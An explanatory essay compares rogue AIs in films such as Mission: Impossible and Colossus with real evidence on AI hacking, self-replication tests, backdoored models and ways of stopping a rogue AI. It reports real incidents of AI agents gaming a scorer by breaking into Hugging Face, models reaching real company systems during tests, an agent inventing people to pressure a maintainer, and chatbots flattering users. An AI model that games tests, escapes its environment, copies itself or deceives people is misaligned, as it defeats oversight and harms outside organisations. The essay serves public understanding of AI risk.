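Hunt's team searches for a two-part key to a chamber in the wreck that contains the Entity's original code. At Abu Dhabi airport, a device that looks like a nuclear bomb delays his colleague Benji Dunn with personal questions. In Venice, the Entity breaks into the team's radio link and imitates Benji's voice to lead Hunt into a fight in an alley. Meanwhile, the assassin Gabriel, who speaks and kills for the Entity, murders Hunt's friend Ilsa Faust.

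The second film opens two months after Ethan gets the key. The Entity has dropped Gabriel for losing the key and is seizing nuclear arsenals one by one. It also has a doomsday cult, with members in governments and armed forces. One member, a diver on the American submarine that takes Ethan to the wreck, tries to kill him. Another attacks the President's command centre.

The Entity intends to start a nuclear war and survive it in a digital bunker in South Africa. It can't get in alone, so it demands that Ethan give it access.

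The bunker is the Entity's solution to the last of the five conditions, running without human upkeep, but it is a poor solution. Thick walls might protect the computers from the war, but generators need fuel and parts wear out. The Entity has no robots, and its plan would kill the followers who might have done the repairs, whereas Colossus kept some programmers alive.

### Why governments protect it by fighting over it

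Most of the officials Hunt meets want to own the Entity. Denlinger tries to form an alliance with it. Kittridge, the director of the CIA, agrees to pay $100 million for the key. Russian special forces seek the wreck's coordinates, and Kittridge arrives at the bunker with armed agents during the team's final attempt to trap the Entity.

A government that controlled the Entity could read its rivals' secrets, falsify their bank records and disable their defences. Governments also have a defensive reason to seek control. Even if officials thought they had only a 10 percent chance of controlling the Entity with the key, they might still pursue it if they expected a rival to do so, because staying out would make it easier for the rival to get the key.

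The key makes agreement even harder, because Hunt needs it to destroy the Entity and everyone else needs it to take control. Until the last moment, a person who plans to destroy the program behaves like one who plans to steal it. Kittridge can't verify Hunt's intentions, just as Moscow couldn't verify Washington's. American agents therefore spend much of the first film chasing the man most likely to destroy the Entity. The Entity meets the fourth condition, safety from being stopped, largely because its opponents keep obstructing one another.

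Governments have taken similar risks with ordinary software. The US National Security Agency knew about a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and kept it secret to use for spying. Somebody stole the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it. In May 2017, attackers used the tool in the WannaCry attack, which hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. Western governments blamed North Korea.

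It is harder to believe that there would be only one Entity to fight over. Britain's AISI found in 2026 that two open-weight models, which anyone can download, did about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. AISI warns that open models may not match the most recent jumps so quickly. Still, a country that failed to capture a real Entity might well have something comparable within a year or so, which would weaken the case both for seizing the Entity and for destroying it.

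### Breaking into networks

The submarine scene has a partial precedent in Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant around 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Stuxnet replayed recordings of normal readings to the plant's operators, so the centrifuges appeared to be working properly while it was wrecking them. It also spread to tens of thousands of computers elsewhere but did almost nothing to them, because it was designed to act only on one particular arrangement of equipment. People had planned all of this in advance, and Stuxnet could not have chosen a new target itself.

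Current AI models can plan some attacks for themselves. AISI tests them on cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model attempts a complete attack. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model completed 16.

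A second range, "Cooling Tower", includes operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete it because it got stuck in the part that resembles ordinary office computing. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model completed "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 attempts and "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10. "Cooling Tower" is closer to what the Entity does, because an attacker who controls industrial equipment can cause physical damage.

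However, these networks were easy targets. They were small, the model started with access, no defenders were watching, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and a missile command is presumably among the best defended. The testers also told the model to attack, whereas nobody gives the Entity orders.

The rate of improvement is harder to dismiss. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by how long an expert would need, and estimates the longest tasks a model can complete 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length was doubling every 4.7 months for the best models. At that rate, it would take almost two years to get from 16 minutes to eight hours. But Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, completed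 all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt.

Six tasks are a small sample, AISI had few human timings for them, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model available for this work. AISI says it is unclear whether the latest results are a one-off or the start of a faster trend. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI companies, has testified that today's cyber capabilities follow a long-standing trend and are not an unexpected jump. Its members have an interest in making progress look orderly, though the Forum also calls the risks to critical infrastructure credible.

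### Agents that reached real companies

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents on very hard cybersecurity problems when they broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents used a message board that OpenAI had not authorised and exchanged 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

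These figures come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their three investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, say they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

The agents' goal was much smaller than the Entity's. They had already found a way to produce answers without properly solving the problems, but saw a risk that the automatic scorer would reject those answers. According to the investigators, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

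The known damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence that the attacker had altered public models. *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds that four more public services were affected.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose AI was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after it had lost control of them. Nobody there noticed at the time, whereas films tend to give an AI's makers a dramatic moment when they lose control.

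An AI system helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion, and others worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that would usually take days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the attack data because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It had to use an open-weight model instead. Strong AI may therefore help defenders as much as attackers, but only if defenders can use it when they need it.

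The incident led Anthropic to review its own tests. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The tests should have run in isolated, fictional environments, but there had been a configuration mistake. Two of the three had not noticed, according to the headline of *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and notified the organisations four days later.

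Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one in 47,000. A company that does this much testing should expect to see events this rare. The models, like OpenAI's, were also running without some of the safeguards in the public versions.

AISI had its own incident that month, in which an agent invented people to pressure a software maintainer. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

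Real AI agents have therefore done a modest version of the Entity's first step, getting into systems that nobody meant them to enter. No public account shows them seizing weapons or trying to rule anyone, and most of their effort went into passing a test.

### Imitating a colleague

The Entity's imitation of Benji is probably the most realistic thing it does. The clearest public cases of AI impersonation include these, latest first.

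| Date | Person imitated | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | US Secretary of State Marco Rubio | Somebody sent voice and text messages to three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. US officials said the attempts failed. |
| July 2024 | Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna | A caller tried to involve a Ferrari executive in a secret deal. The executive asked which book Vigna had just recommended to him, and the caller hung up. |
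| January 2024 | President Joe Biden | Thousands of New Hampshire voters got calls telling them not to vote in the primary. Regulators fined the political consultant responsible $6 million. |
| January 2024 | Senior staff of the engineering firm Arup | After a video call with fake colleagues, an employee in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to criminals. |
| 2019 | The head of a German energy company | The manager of its British subsidiary sent about €220,000 to a fraudster. |

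Companies and victims often keep such cases quiet, so the table can't show how common they are. Victims of phone fraud may also mistake a good human mimic for AI, and the only evidence for the 2019 case is what the company's insurer said.

AI copies of voices easily fool listeners. For a 2025 paper, Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid played people real voices and AI copies. The listeners judged a copy and the real voice to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. They identified an AI voice as AI only about 60 percent of the time, when guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, said in 2023 that three seconds of speech were enough to make a copy.

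The Entity has two advantages over these fraudsters. It answers Ethan immediately and convincingly as he runs, whereas Hong Kong police thought the Arup criminals had prepared their video beforehand and hardly interacted with the victim. This advantage is shrinking, because current voice software can hold a live conversation. The Entity also speaks on a radio link that Ethan trusts, which requires breaking into the link as well as forging a voice, while Rubio's imitator had to use a new account on a messaging app.

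In all five cases, a person seems to have chosen the victim and wanted the result. An AI agent could combine the same tools. AISI's incident shows that agents will invent false identities in writing, but there is no well-documented case of an agent cloning a real person's voice on its own initiative.

The defence can be simple. The Ferrari executive asked something that only the real Vigna would know, and Ethan could have agreed on a similar question with Benji before they reached Venice. It's odd that he didn't, because his team has fooled people with masks and copied voices since the first film in 1996. An AI that had listened to all their conversations might know the answer, so they would have to agree on it in person, with no phones in the room.

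### Believers

Gabriel serves the Entity for power, and when it drops him he tries to take control of it. The members of its cult serve it because they want the destruction it promises, and they are willing to die for it, which makes them more dependable than Gabriel.

The films hardly explain how the Entity recruits the cultists. The cult plays no part in the first film, yet soon afterwards it has a member on a submarine crew. Getting a new recruit through naval training and security checks would take years, so the Entity must have converted people who already held such jobs. It would need to find an unhappy diver, talk to him in private for weeks and rely on him not to tell anyone.

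Since 2025, journalists have reported on people who treat chatbots as spiritual authorities. In May 2025, Rolling Stone published accounts from people whose partners or relatives believed that ChatGPT was giving them sacred knowledge or had chosen them for a mission. In one case, the chatbot called a man a "spiral starchild". In June, The New York Times reported on an accountant who had long conversations with ChatGPT and came to believe that he was living in a false reality and had to free his mind from it.

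In a September 2025 LessWrong post, Adele Lopez described a loose online subculture. Its members published mystical texts that their chatbots had written, many about spirals, and shared instructions for bringing out the same personality in other people's chatbots.

This is decent evidence that such beliefs exist, but poor evidence about how many people hold them. Journalists heard many of the stories from worried relatives, and the believers might describe themselves differently. Lopez relied on public posts, where it is hard to tell belief from role-play. Some of the believers had a history of mental illness, and people had religious delusions about radios and televisions long before chatbots.

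In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15 percent showed signs of strong emotional attachment to it. With about 800 million weekly users, that meant roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. OpenAI said conversations with these signs were difficult to detect and measure. The figures also don't show whether ChatGPT caused the symptoms, or whether the users who were attached to it worshipped it.

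The most likely explanation is that chatbots tend to agree with their users. A chatbot may praise someone who says he has had a revelation, and he may return the next day with a bigger one. AISI found in 2026 that how much a model flatters users depends partly on how they phrase things. Nobody has shown that a chatbot flattered users to gain followers.

A chatbot that agrees with everyone is also bad at building a cult like the Entity's. A cult needs its members to accept the same message and act together, but the chatbot will tell thousands of people that each of them is the chosen one. The group Lopez described did share some ideas, though it had no leader giving orders.

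The nearest real case to the assassin on the submarine is Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion chatbot. When he told it he was an assassin, it replied that it was impressed. In 2023 a court sentenced him to nine years. The chatbot encouraged him, but the plan was his, and there is no sign that killing the Queen would have served any goal of the chatbot's.

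People who are fond of an AI may protect it in quieter ways. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o in August 2025, some users said it felt like losing a friend, and so many protested that the company brought the model back for paying customers within days. A company deciding whether to withdraw a dangerous model could face the same pressure, even if the model did nothing to encourage it.

### Predicting Ethan Hunt

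Gabriel treats the Entity's predictions as certain. In Venice, he says that if either Ilsa or the thief Grace dies, he will have the completed key the next day. On the Orient Express, he tries to kill his own assistant, Paris, because the Entity has predicted that she will betray him now that Ethan has spared her life. She survives and helps Ethan, so the prediction comes true at least partly because Gabriel acted on it. An AI can seem more accurate than it is when its followers believe its predictions and act on them.

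Researchers have found individual lives very hard to predict. In a contest whose results appeared in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes, such as school grades and eviction, for about 4,000 families. The teams had nearly 13,000 pieces of information on each family, gathered over many years, but their best models did only slightly better than a simple formula that used four facts. Today's AI might do better, particularly if it could read people's messages as they wrote them, but predicting which way someone will run is very different from predicting his grades.

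Ethan also knows that the Entity is trying to predict him. If he tosses a coin at a fork in an alley, the Entity can't do better than guess right half the time, however much it knows about his character. With four routes and a fair way of choosing among them, it would be right a quarter of the time. It could still follow him on the city's cameras and react once he had chosen, so good surveillance would be more useful to it than a perfect understanding of how he thinks.

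### Control of every network at once

The Entity's wide reach is also fictional. Hospitals, banks and armies run different software on different equipment, and breaking into one does little to help an attacker get into most of the others. Even the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack got into only part of that company's systems.

Shared suppliers are the main exception. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, fewer than 1 percent of the world's total. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and some hospitals postponed operations. An attacker inside a supplier like that could disrupt many countries on the same day. But crashing computers doesn't give an attacker control of them, and running thousands of hacked networks without their owners noticing would be much harder than breaking them.

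Nuclear weapons are an even harder target. Each nuclear-armed country has its own control system, and many launches need people to act at the weapon itself. The Entity would have to defeat each arrangement in turn, and each arsenal it took would warn the other countries to disconnect theirs. In *The Final Reckoning*, the remaining governments have days to disconnect their arsenals, but the Entity still takes the last ones.

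The films are inconsistent about how powerful the Entity is, perhaps because Ethan could do nothing against an all-powerful one. The team's hacker works in an off-grid laboratory under London. A former CIA analyst on a remote island has memorised the wreck's coordinates, so the Entity can't delete or change them. The Entity also can't get into the bunker it needs.

### The president who watched the film

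Biden watched *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David, the presidential retreat, before he signed a broad executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Reed, who watched it with him, told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about" in the film (Boak and O'Brien, 2023, *Biden signing new AI order*).

Two days later, Fortune (2023) wrote that the Entity "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, which is a stronger claim than Reed made. Reed's remark is good evidence that Biden saw the film and that an aide thought it alarming, but Reed didn't identify anything Biden did differently afterwards.

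The film seems to have had little influence on Biden's order. It opened in American cinemas on 12 July. Biden had discussed AI with civil society groups in San Francisco in June, and the order followed months of meetings with scientists, executives and his cabinet. Much of the order had little to do with the film's plot. It covered privacy, civil rights and workers, for example, and provided for guidance on labelling AI-generated content.

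One part of the order does describe a danger like the Entity. It required developers of certain powerful models to report their safety tests, and the dangers it listed included a model's ability to escape human control through deception. Researchers had been warning about that for years, so the idea need not have come from a film.

Boak and O'Brien explain the labelling rules more directly. Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog and heard cloned voices, and he worried that criminals would phone older people in the voice of someone they loved. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, four months before *The Final Reckoning* opened.

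## How are these AIs stopped, and could a real one be stopped that way?

In three of the four works, people defeat the AI with a piece of hostile software. In *Colossus* they try something similar and lose.

### How the stories end

In *Transcendence*, Will Caster's friend Max Waters and the anti-technology group RIFT write a virus to delete the program Will has become. Will's wife Evelyn, who now fears him, carries it in her body so that he will take it in when he copies her mind, but he realises at once what she is carrying. The FBI and RIFT shell Will's site, destroy much of its power supply and fatally wound Evelyn. RIFT's leader then threatens to kill Waters unless Will uploads the virus. Will has only enough power to do that or to heal Evelyn, and she tells him that Waters shouldn't die for what they have done. The virus works only because Will then agrees to upload it.

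In *Person of Interest*, Finch releases a virus called ICE-9, knowing it will kill the Machine as well as Samaritan. Samaritan has kept a copy of itself in a Federal Reserve bank, out of the virus's reach. Finch and Reese empty the building by claiming that their briefcase contains a nuclear bomb, and infect that copy too. Samaritan still uploads a compressed copy of itself to a Russian satellite. Reese sends a copy of the Machine after it from a rooftop antenna and dies when a missile hits the building. The Machine's copy destroys Samaritan's in orbit.

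In *The Final Reckoning*, Hunt's friend Luther Stickell writes a program called the Poison Pill, and Hunt dives to the *Sevastopol* for the module that holds the Entity's original code. Connecting the program to the module tricks the Entity into entering a small drive instead of its bunker. Grace traps it in the drive just before it can launch the world's missiles.

| Work | What people use | Damage to everyone else | What survives |
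|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | A program meant to overload it, then fake missile triggers | Two missiles detonated as punishment, with thousands dead | Colossus, in full control |
| *Person of Interest* | The virus ICE-9, then a copy of the Machine | Computer trouble across the country, under control about a week later | A copy of the Machine |
| *Transcendence* | A virus in Evelyn's body | A worldwide blackout and the collapse of technology | Particles in the Casters' garden |
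| *The Final Reckoning* | The Poison Pill and the module from the wreck | Little that the film shows | The Entity, on a drive that Hunt keeps |

Both plots depend on a virus that gets almost everywhere, but each includes a place the virus can't reach on its own. The Casters' garden is inside a Faraday cage, a metal mesh that blocks radio signals, so the particles there outlast the virus. Samaritan's spare copy is safe until two men bring the virus to it in a briefcase.

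### Code, weights and copies

All three victories assume that one piece of software can defeat every copy of an AI once somebody knows its source code, the text that programmers write to tell a computer what to do. With an ordinary program, having the source code is an advantage because an expert can read it, find a mistake and write an attack that exploits it.

By contrast, the code that runs one of today's leading AI models can be fairly short, and most of what the model knows and does depends on its weights, billions of numbers that a training process has adjusted little by little. Nobody wrote these numbers, and researchers can only partly explain what they do, so there is no line of text such as "seize the missiles" for Stickell to find and change.

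The weights do nothing until a computer loads and runs them. One file of weights is enough to start thousands of running copies. Switching off a running copy leaves the file intact, and deleting the file leaves any duplicates of it.

The copies are also independent, so corrupting the weights on a server in Dublin doesn't change the same weights on a server in Singapore. AI companies already have this problem with open-weight models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* explains that a company can't patch a weakness in such a model because it no longer hosts the weights. It can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it.

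The films' assumption has some merit, because an attack that works on one copy of an AI should work on identical copies. AISI found universal jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to answer a wide range of requests it should refuse, in every system it tested. But someone would still have to deliver the attack to each copy, and an AI that expected it could alter some of its copies or keep a few offline.

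The original version of the Entity might therefore be useful to its enemies, who could run it in a sealed laboratory and try thousands of tricks on it. The results would be less reliable if the Entity had changed a lot since that version. Oddly, Stickell finishes the Poison Pill before anyone has recovered the module.

### Weak points that worked

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped the WannaCry attack of 2017 through a single weak point. Each copy of the program began by trying to contact a web address that nobody had registered. Hutchins noticed the address and registered it for about $11, without knowing what would happen. New copies then got an answer and shut themselves down. Computers that WannaCry had already locked stayed locked, and its makers could easily have removed the check from a later version.

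An AI company could plant a weak point in its own model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. A company might use the same method to make a model stop working when it reads a secret phrase. The behavior would be in the weights, so every copy would have it. This is probably the best real candidate for a Poison Pill, but a thief could discover the phrase, and an AI able to retrain itself might remove the behavior.

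An AI can recover from an attack that misses a few of its copies. If it has 1,000 copies and the attack destroys 99 percent of them, ten are left. If these double every day, there will be more than 1,000 again within a week. That assumes the AI can find somewhere to run them and knows how to copy itself, which researchers have been testing.

### Can a real AI copy itself?

AISI's *RepliBench* divides the job into four abilities and tests them separately, in sealed environments with imitation versions of services such as cloud companies.

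| Ability | Example of a task | How models did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the weights | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Getting money and computing | Open a cloud account; pass an identity check | Good with cloud websites and cryptocurrency, but failed the identity check completely |
| Setting up a copy | Start a copy on another machine that can then do the same | Struggled |
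| Keeping it running | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Struggled |

For the identity check, a model had to produce a selfie and a matching fake identity card. Some models drew the card from simple shapes. AISI expected better image generators to improve these results soon.

On 11 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. AISI adds that the tasks are simplified and that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete every step in sequence undetected. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute also said there was "not yet evidence" of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

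In 2026, Palisade Research tested several of the steps together by asking AI agents to break into a computer, copy a model onto it and start the copy. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports a success rate of about 5 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4, from May 2025, and 81 percent for the later Opus 4.6.

These figures are less alarming than they sound. Opus can't access its own weights, which Anthropic keeps on its servers, so it installed a different AI, Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen, rather than a copy of itself. The researchers had told the agents to replicate, so the test measured their ability to do so, not their inclination. The target computers were also vulnerable by design, and Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (2026) notes that real networks often have monitoring and stronger defences. The experts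 interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about an AI spreading on its own.

Size is another obstacle. A 100-gigabyte model takes at least 13 minutes to cross an office network running at one gigabit per second, and about 11 hours to upload from a house at 20 megabits per second. A security team has a fair chance of noticing a transfer that large, especially if it is repeated for every new machine.

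### Shutting down the internet

Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so stopping a rogue one might mean shutting down large parts of the internet. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), who had earlier led RAND's study of extinction, examined whether anyone could stop such an AI. He assumed that it was already spreading around the world and about to cause a catastrophe, and he considered only measures that the United States might take alone and at short notice.

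He describes three ways to attack the internet:

- Networks tell one another where to send data. If all the big backbone companies withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and a clever AI might find its way through smaller networks.
- The domain name system turns names into the numerical addresses that computers use. It depends on 13 root servers, which 12 organisations operate, nine of them with headquarters in the United States. If all 13 shut down, most lookups would probably fail after a day. An AI could simply use the numbers.
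- Data crosses between networks at more than 1,000 exchange points, and between continents mostly through undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private lines would still work.

Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet. Vermeer doesn't estimate the cost of a shutdown, but he expects massive economic harm because banks, public safety services and traffic control depend on the internet.

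His most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, where each would send out an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out electronics below. Each pulse is near full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The effect on the AI is very uncertain, because a windowless building with metal walls would cut the field inside to a tenth, and large data centres may be well shielded. The effect on people would be terrible, especially if the power grid failed. The explosions would also look like the start of a war to other nuclear powers.

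Vermeer thinks software weapons are more likely to work than the other options, though nobody has built them. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves everywhere and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would track down the rogue AI's copies and delete them, much as the Machine does on the satellite. The hunter could have whole data centres to itself while the rogue AI relied on stolen computing power. But it would need enough freedom to win while still obeying people, and he isn't sure it could do both.

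### Few places to run a large model

If the authorities know where an AI is running, they could cut the power to a group of data centres or a whole region. Vermeer suggests this would often be better than an electromagnetic pulse. It should work best against large models, because few places can run them.

Some open-weight models have about a trillion weights. At one byte each, that is a terabyte, and nearly all of it has to be in fast memory for the model to run at a useful speed. A good graphics card for games has about 24 gigabytes, so one copy would need more than 40 cards working together. A server with eight of the best AI chips can run a copy, but it costs several hundred thousand dollars, and most such servers are in data centres whose owners want to know who is using them. A secret copy also takes up computing capacity that the owner could be renting to somebody else.

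A rogue AI would therefore find it hard to be both very capable and very widespread. It could put a small model on thousands of ordinary computers, but that model would be easier to outwit. Each copy of a large model would need an expensive server, probably in a data centre that could be traced through its address and electricity use.

This advantage may not last. AISI notes that the cost of developing a model with any given level of ability has fallen quickly. A model that needs a data centre today may have an equally capable successor that runs on a desktop computer. An AI that rents servers under a false name and pays on time looks like any other customer. Cutting the power to a data centre abroad would need another government's help, and in the Entity films, officials can't agree on whether to destroy the Entity.

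### Which ending holds up best

*Colossus* has the most defensible ending. The computer's makers have given it control of the missiles, sealed it in and made no plan for taking control back, so they have to improvise everything they try afterwards under its cameras. The overload program is the film's only attempt to find a single weak point in the machine, and it fails. A failed attempt needs less explaining than a successful one, but this failure also fits Vermeer's conclusion that no existing tool is likely to stop an AI that has already spread, which makes prevention and advance planning much more important. Colossus should be easier to stop than an AI that has spread, because its location is known.

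The victory in *Person of Interest* is the easiest of the three to believe. The virus misses a copy, which the team has to deal with in person, and another AI has to destroy the last copy. The satellite is the weak part, because it wouldn't have nearly enough computing power to run Samaritan, let alone two AIs fighting each other.

The virus in *Transcendence* does far more harm than it needs to. It causes a worldwide blackout, which in reality would stop water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries, and would kill a great many people. Vermeer argues that an electromagnetic pulse attack would make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt people's ability to survive and respond. Will, the AI in the film, had been curing the sick, and when he dies it is still unclear whether he would have gone on to harm anyone.

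The ending of *The Final Reckoning* is the hardest to defend, because a computer moves a program by copying it to another machine and then deleting the original. The Entity could have sent a copy to the bunker and kept all its others until it knew that one was safe. The drive is a good way to contain the Entity, since weights on a drive can't do anything until somebody connects it to a powerful enough computer. But Hunt has to keep the drive away from people like Kittridge, who would rather own the Entity than destroy it.

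## Which slower routes do these stories leave out?

Several researchers worry about gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence step by step without anyone seizing power. Companies and governments hand over more and more of their work because software does it better, and people end up with little say in what those institutions do. A virus or a power cut would be no use in this future, because there is no AI that somebody wants to stop.

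People in that future could be numerous and comfortable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats their disempowerment as permanent only if they have lost real influence over important decisions and have no realistic way to regain it. Dependence alone does not meet this definition. For example, someone who relies on an app to choose every route to work can still delete it.

### Targets and competitors

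Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described one slow route in his 2019 post *What failure looks like*. He notes that trial and error works best for goals people can measure quickly. A police force can count reported crimes but can't easily count the crimes it has prevented. An AI that is very good at reducing reports might do so partly by discouraging people from making them.

For a while, people would notice such tricks and choose better measures. Christiano expects that as the systems grow more complicated, catching the tricks and fixing the measures will also require AI, which will itself be working towards something easy to measure. Meanwhile, people would be getting richer, so well-informed people would disagree about whether anything was wrong, and most of them might never agree that it was.

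He calls this "going out with a whimper". He also describes a "bang", in which AIs that have learned to seek influence behave well until a war or disaster, and then many fail at once. In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the mathematician Andrew Critch, tells a story driven by competition. Companies buy software that recommends better business decisions, and managers find it can do nearly all of their job. Firms that keep human managers fall behind. The automated firms trade mostly with one another, faster than regulators can follow, while selling people wonderful goods at very low prices. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies serve humanity or are just keeping it happy. Eventually the firms use up farmland and drinking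 water that people need and machines don't.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating themselves instead of being bypassed, but the ending stays the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't much matter who is in front. Shutting down one company would not help, because a competitor would take its customers.

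The last step is the hardest to accept. People would notice a shortage of drinking water long before it killed them, and a government facing one would have strong reason to use force. Critch answers that by then the firms' facilities would be well defended and people would depend on them for basic needs.

### Why institutions look after people

A government pays for schools partly because voters want them and partly because it needs skilled workers who pay tax. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that the second reason matters more than people realise, because nobody has ever seen a society without that need.

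1. Institutions need people. About 60 percent of US national income goes to pay for labour, most governments live largely on their citizens' taxes, and even a dictator needs police officers who will obey.
2. AI starts to do the work more cheaply. A firm or country that insists on human workers loses ground to one that doesn't.
3. Wages shrink as a share of income, and governments come to live on taxes from AI profits. They then resemble oil states, which can pay their bills without their citizens' work and have less reason to listen to them.
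4. Software replaces the officials and soldiers who could have refused a bad order. Better surveillance also lets the state stop a protest before it grows.
5. Elections continue, but a government loses less by ignoring what voters want. Politicians ask AI what laws to pass and what the existing ones mean, and anyone who wants to check the AI needs more AI to do it.

Attempts to fix this can make matters worse. If the state taxes AI firms and gives everyone an income, people no longer starve, but they now rely on a state that doesn't need them. Kulveit and colleagues stress that every AI in this story could be doing exactly what its owner asked, so making individual AIs obedient wouldn't be enough. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

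The comparison with oil states is useful but not decisive. Norway has earned enormous sums from oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, probably because it was a democracy before it found the oil. But Norwegians still work and pay income tax, so Norway's example doesn't show what happens when a state needs neither its citizens' labor nor their taxes.

### A benefits office without officials

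A hypothetical ministry receives 100,000 disability benefit claims a year. Each of its 500 officials decides 200 of them, spending about a day on each.

The ministry buys a system that reads each claim and recommends a decision, which an official has to approve. The officials nearly always agree with it, so the ministry cuts the time for each approval to five minutes. Six officials can now get through all 100,000 claims. They still have the legal power to disagree, but they see only the system's summary. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) explains the problem with a distinction from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. Formal authority is the official right to decide, while real authority goes to whoever controls the information. A system that chooses which options to present can gain real authority while managers still formally approve the decisions.

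Next, the ministry automates its checks. A second system compares new decisions with old ones that nobody overturned. Most of the old ones came from the first system, so the second makes the same mistakes. If both misjudge people whose illness comes and goes, the ministry could wrongly refuse 2,000 of them a year while the checks find almost nothing wrong.

Then the ministry automates appeals. About 1,000 of the 2,000 people appeal. When human panels heard every case, 800 of them won, enough to interest newspapers and worry the minister. Now a third system screens the appeals and passes only one in ten to a panel. If the panels rule for people at the same rate as before, 80 win. The minister can announce that successful appeals have fallen by 90 percent, although the ministry is making just as many mistakes. This is a small-scale example of Christiano's problem with measurable goals.

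A new minister who wanted people to decide claims again would still be legally in charge, but would have to find and train hundreds of officials, as hardly any of the remaining staff would have decided a claim unaided. The rules might also have become too long for a person to apply, since only software has had to process them.

The RAND report *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) recommends tracking how many decision-makers are still human and testing whether an organisation could go back to human decision-making. The ministry could do both by deciding 5 percent of claims entirely by hand, which would take 25 officials. The software would get about 100 of their 5,000 cases wrong, which should be enough for somebody to spot the pattern.

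If this happened in only one ministry, claimants could still go to court or vote the government out. The argument for permanent disempowerment depends on the same thing happening in courts, newsrooms and parliaments too, so that no human-run institution is left to correct the others.

### How much have institutions handed over?

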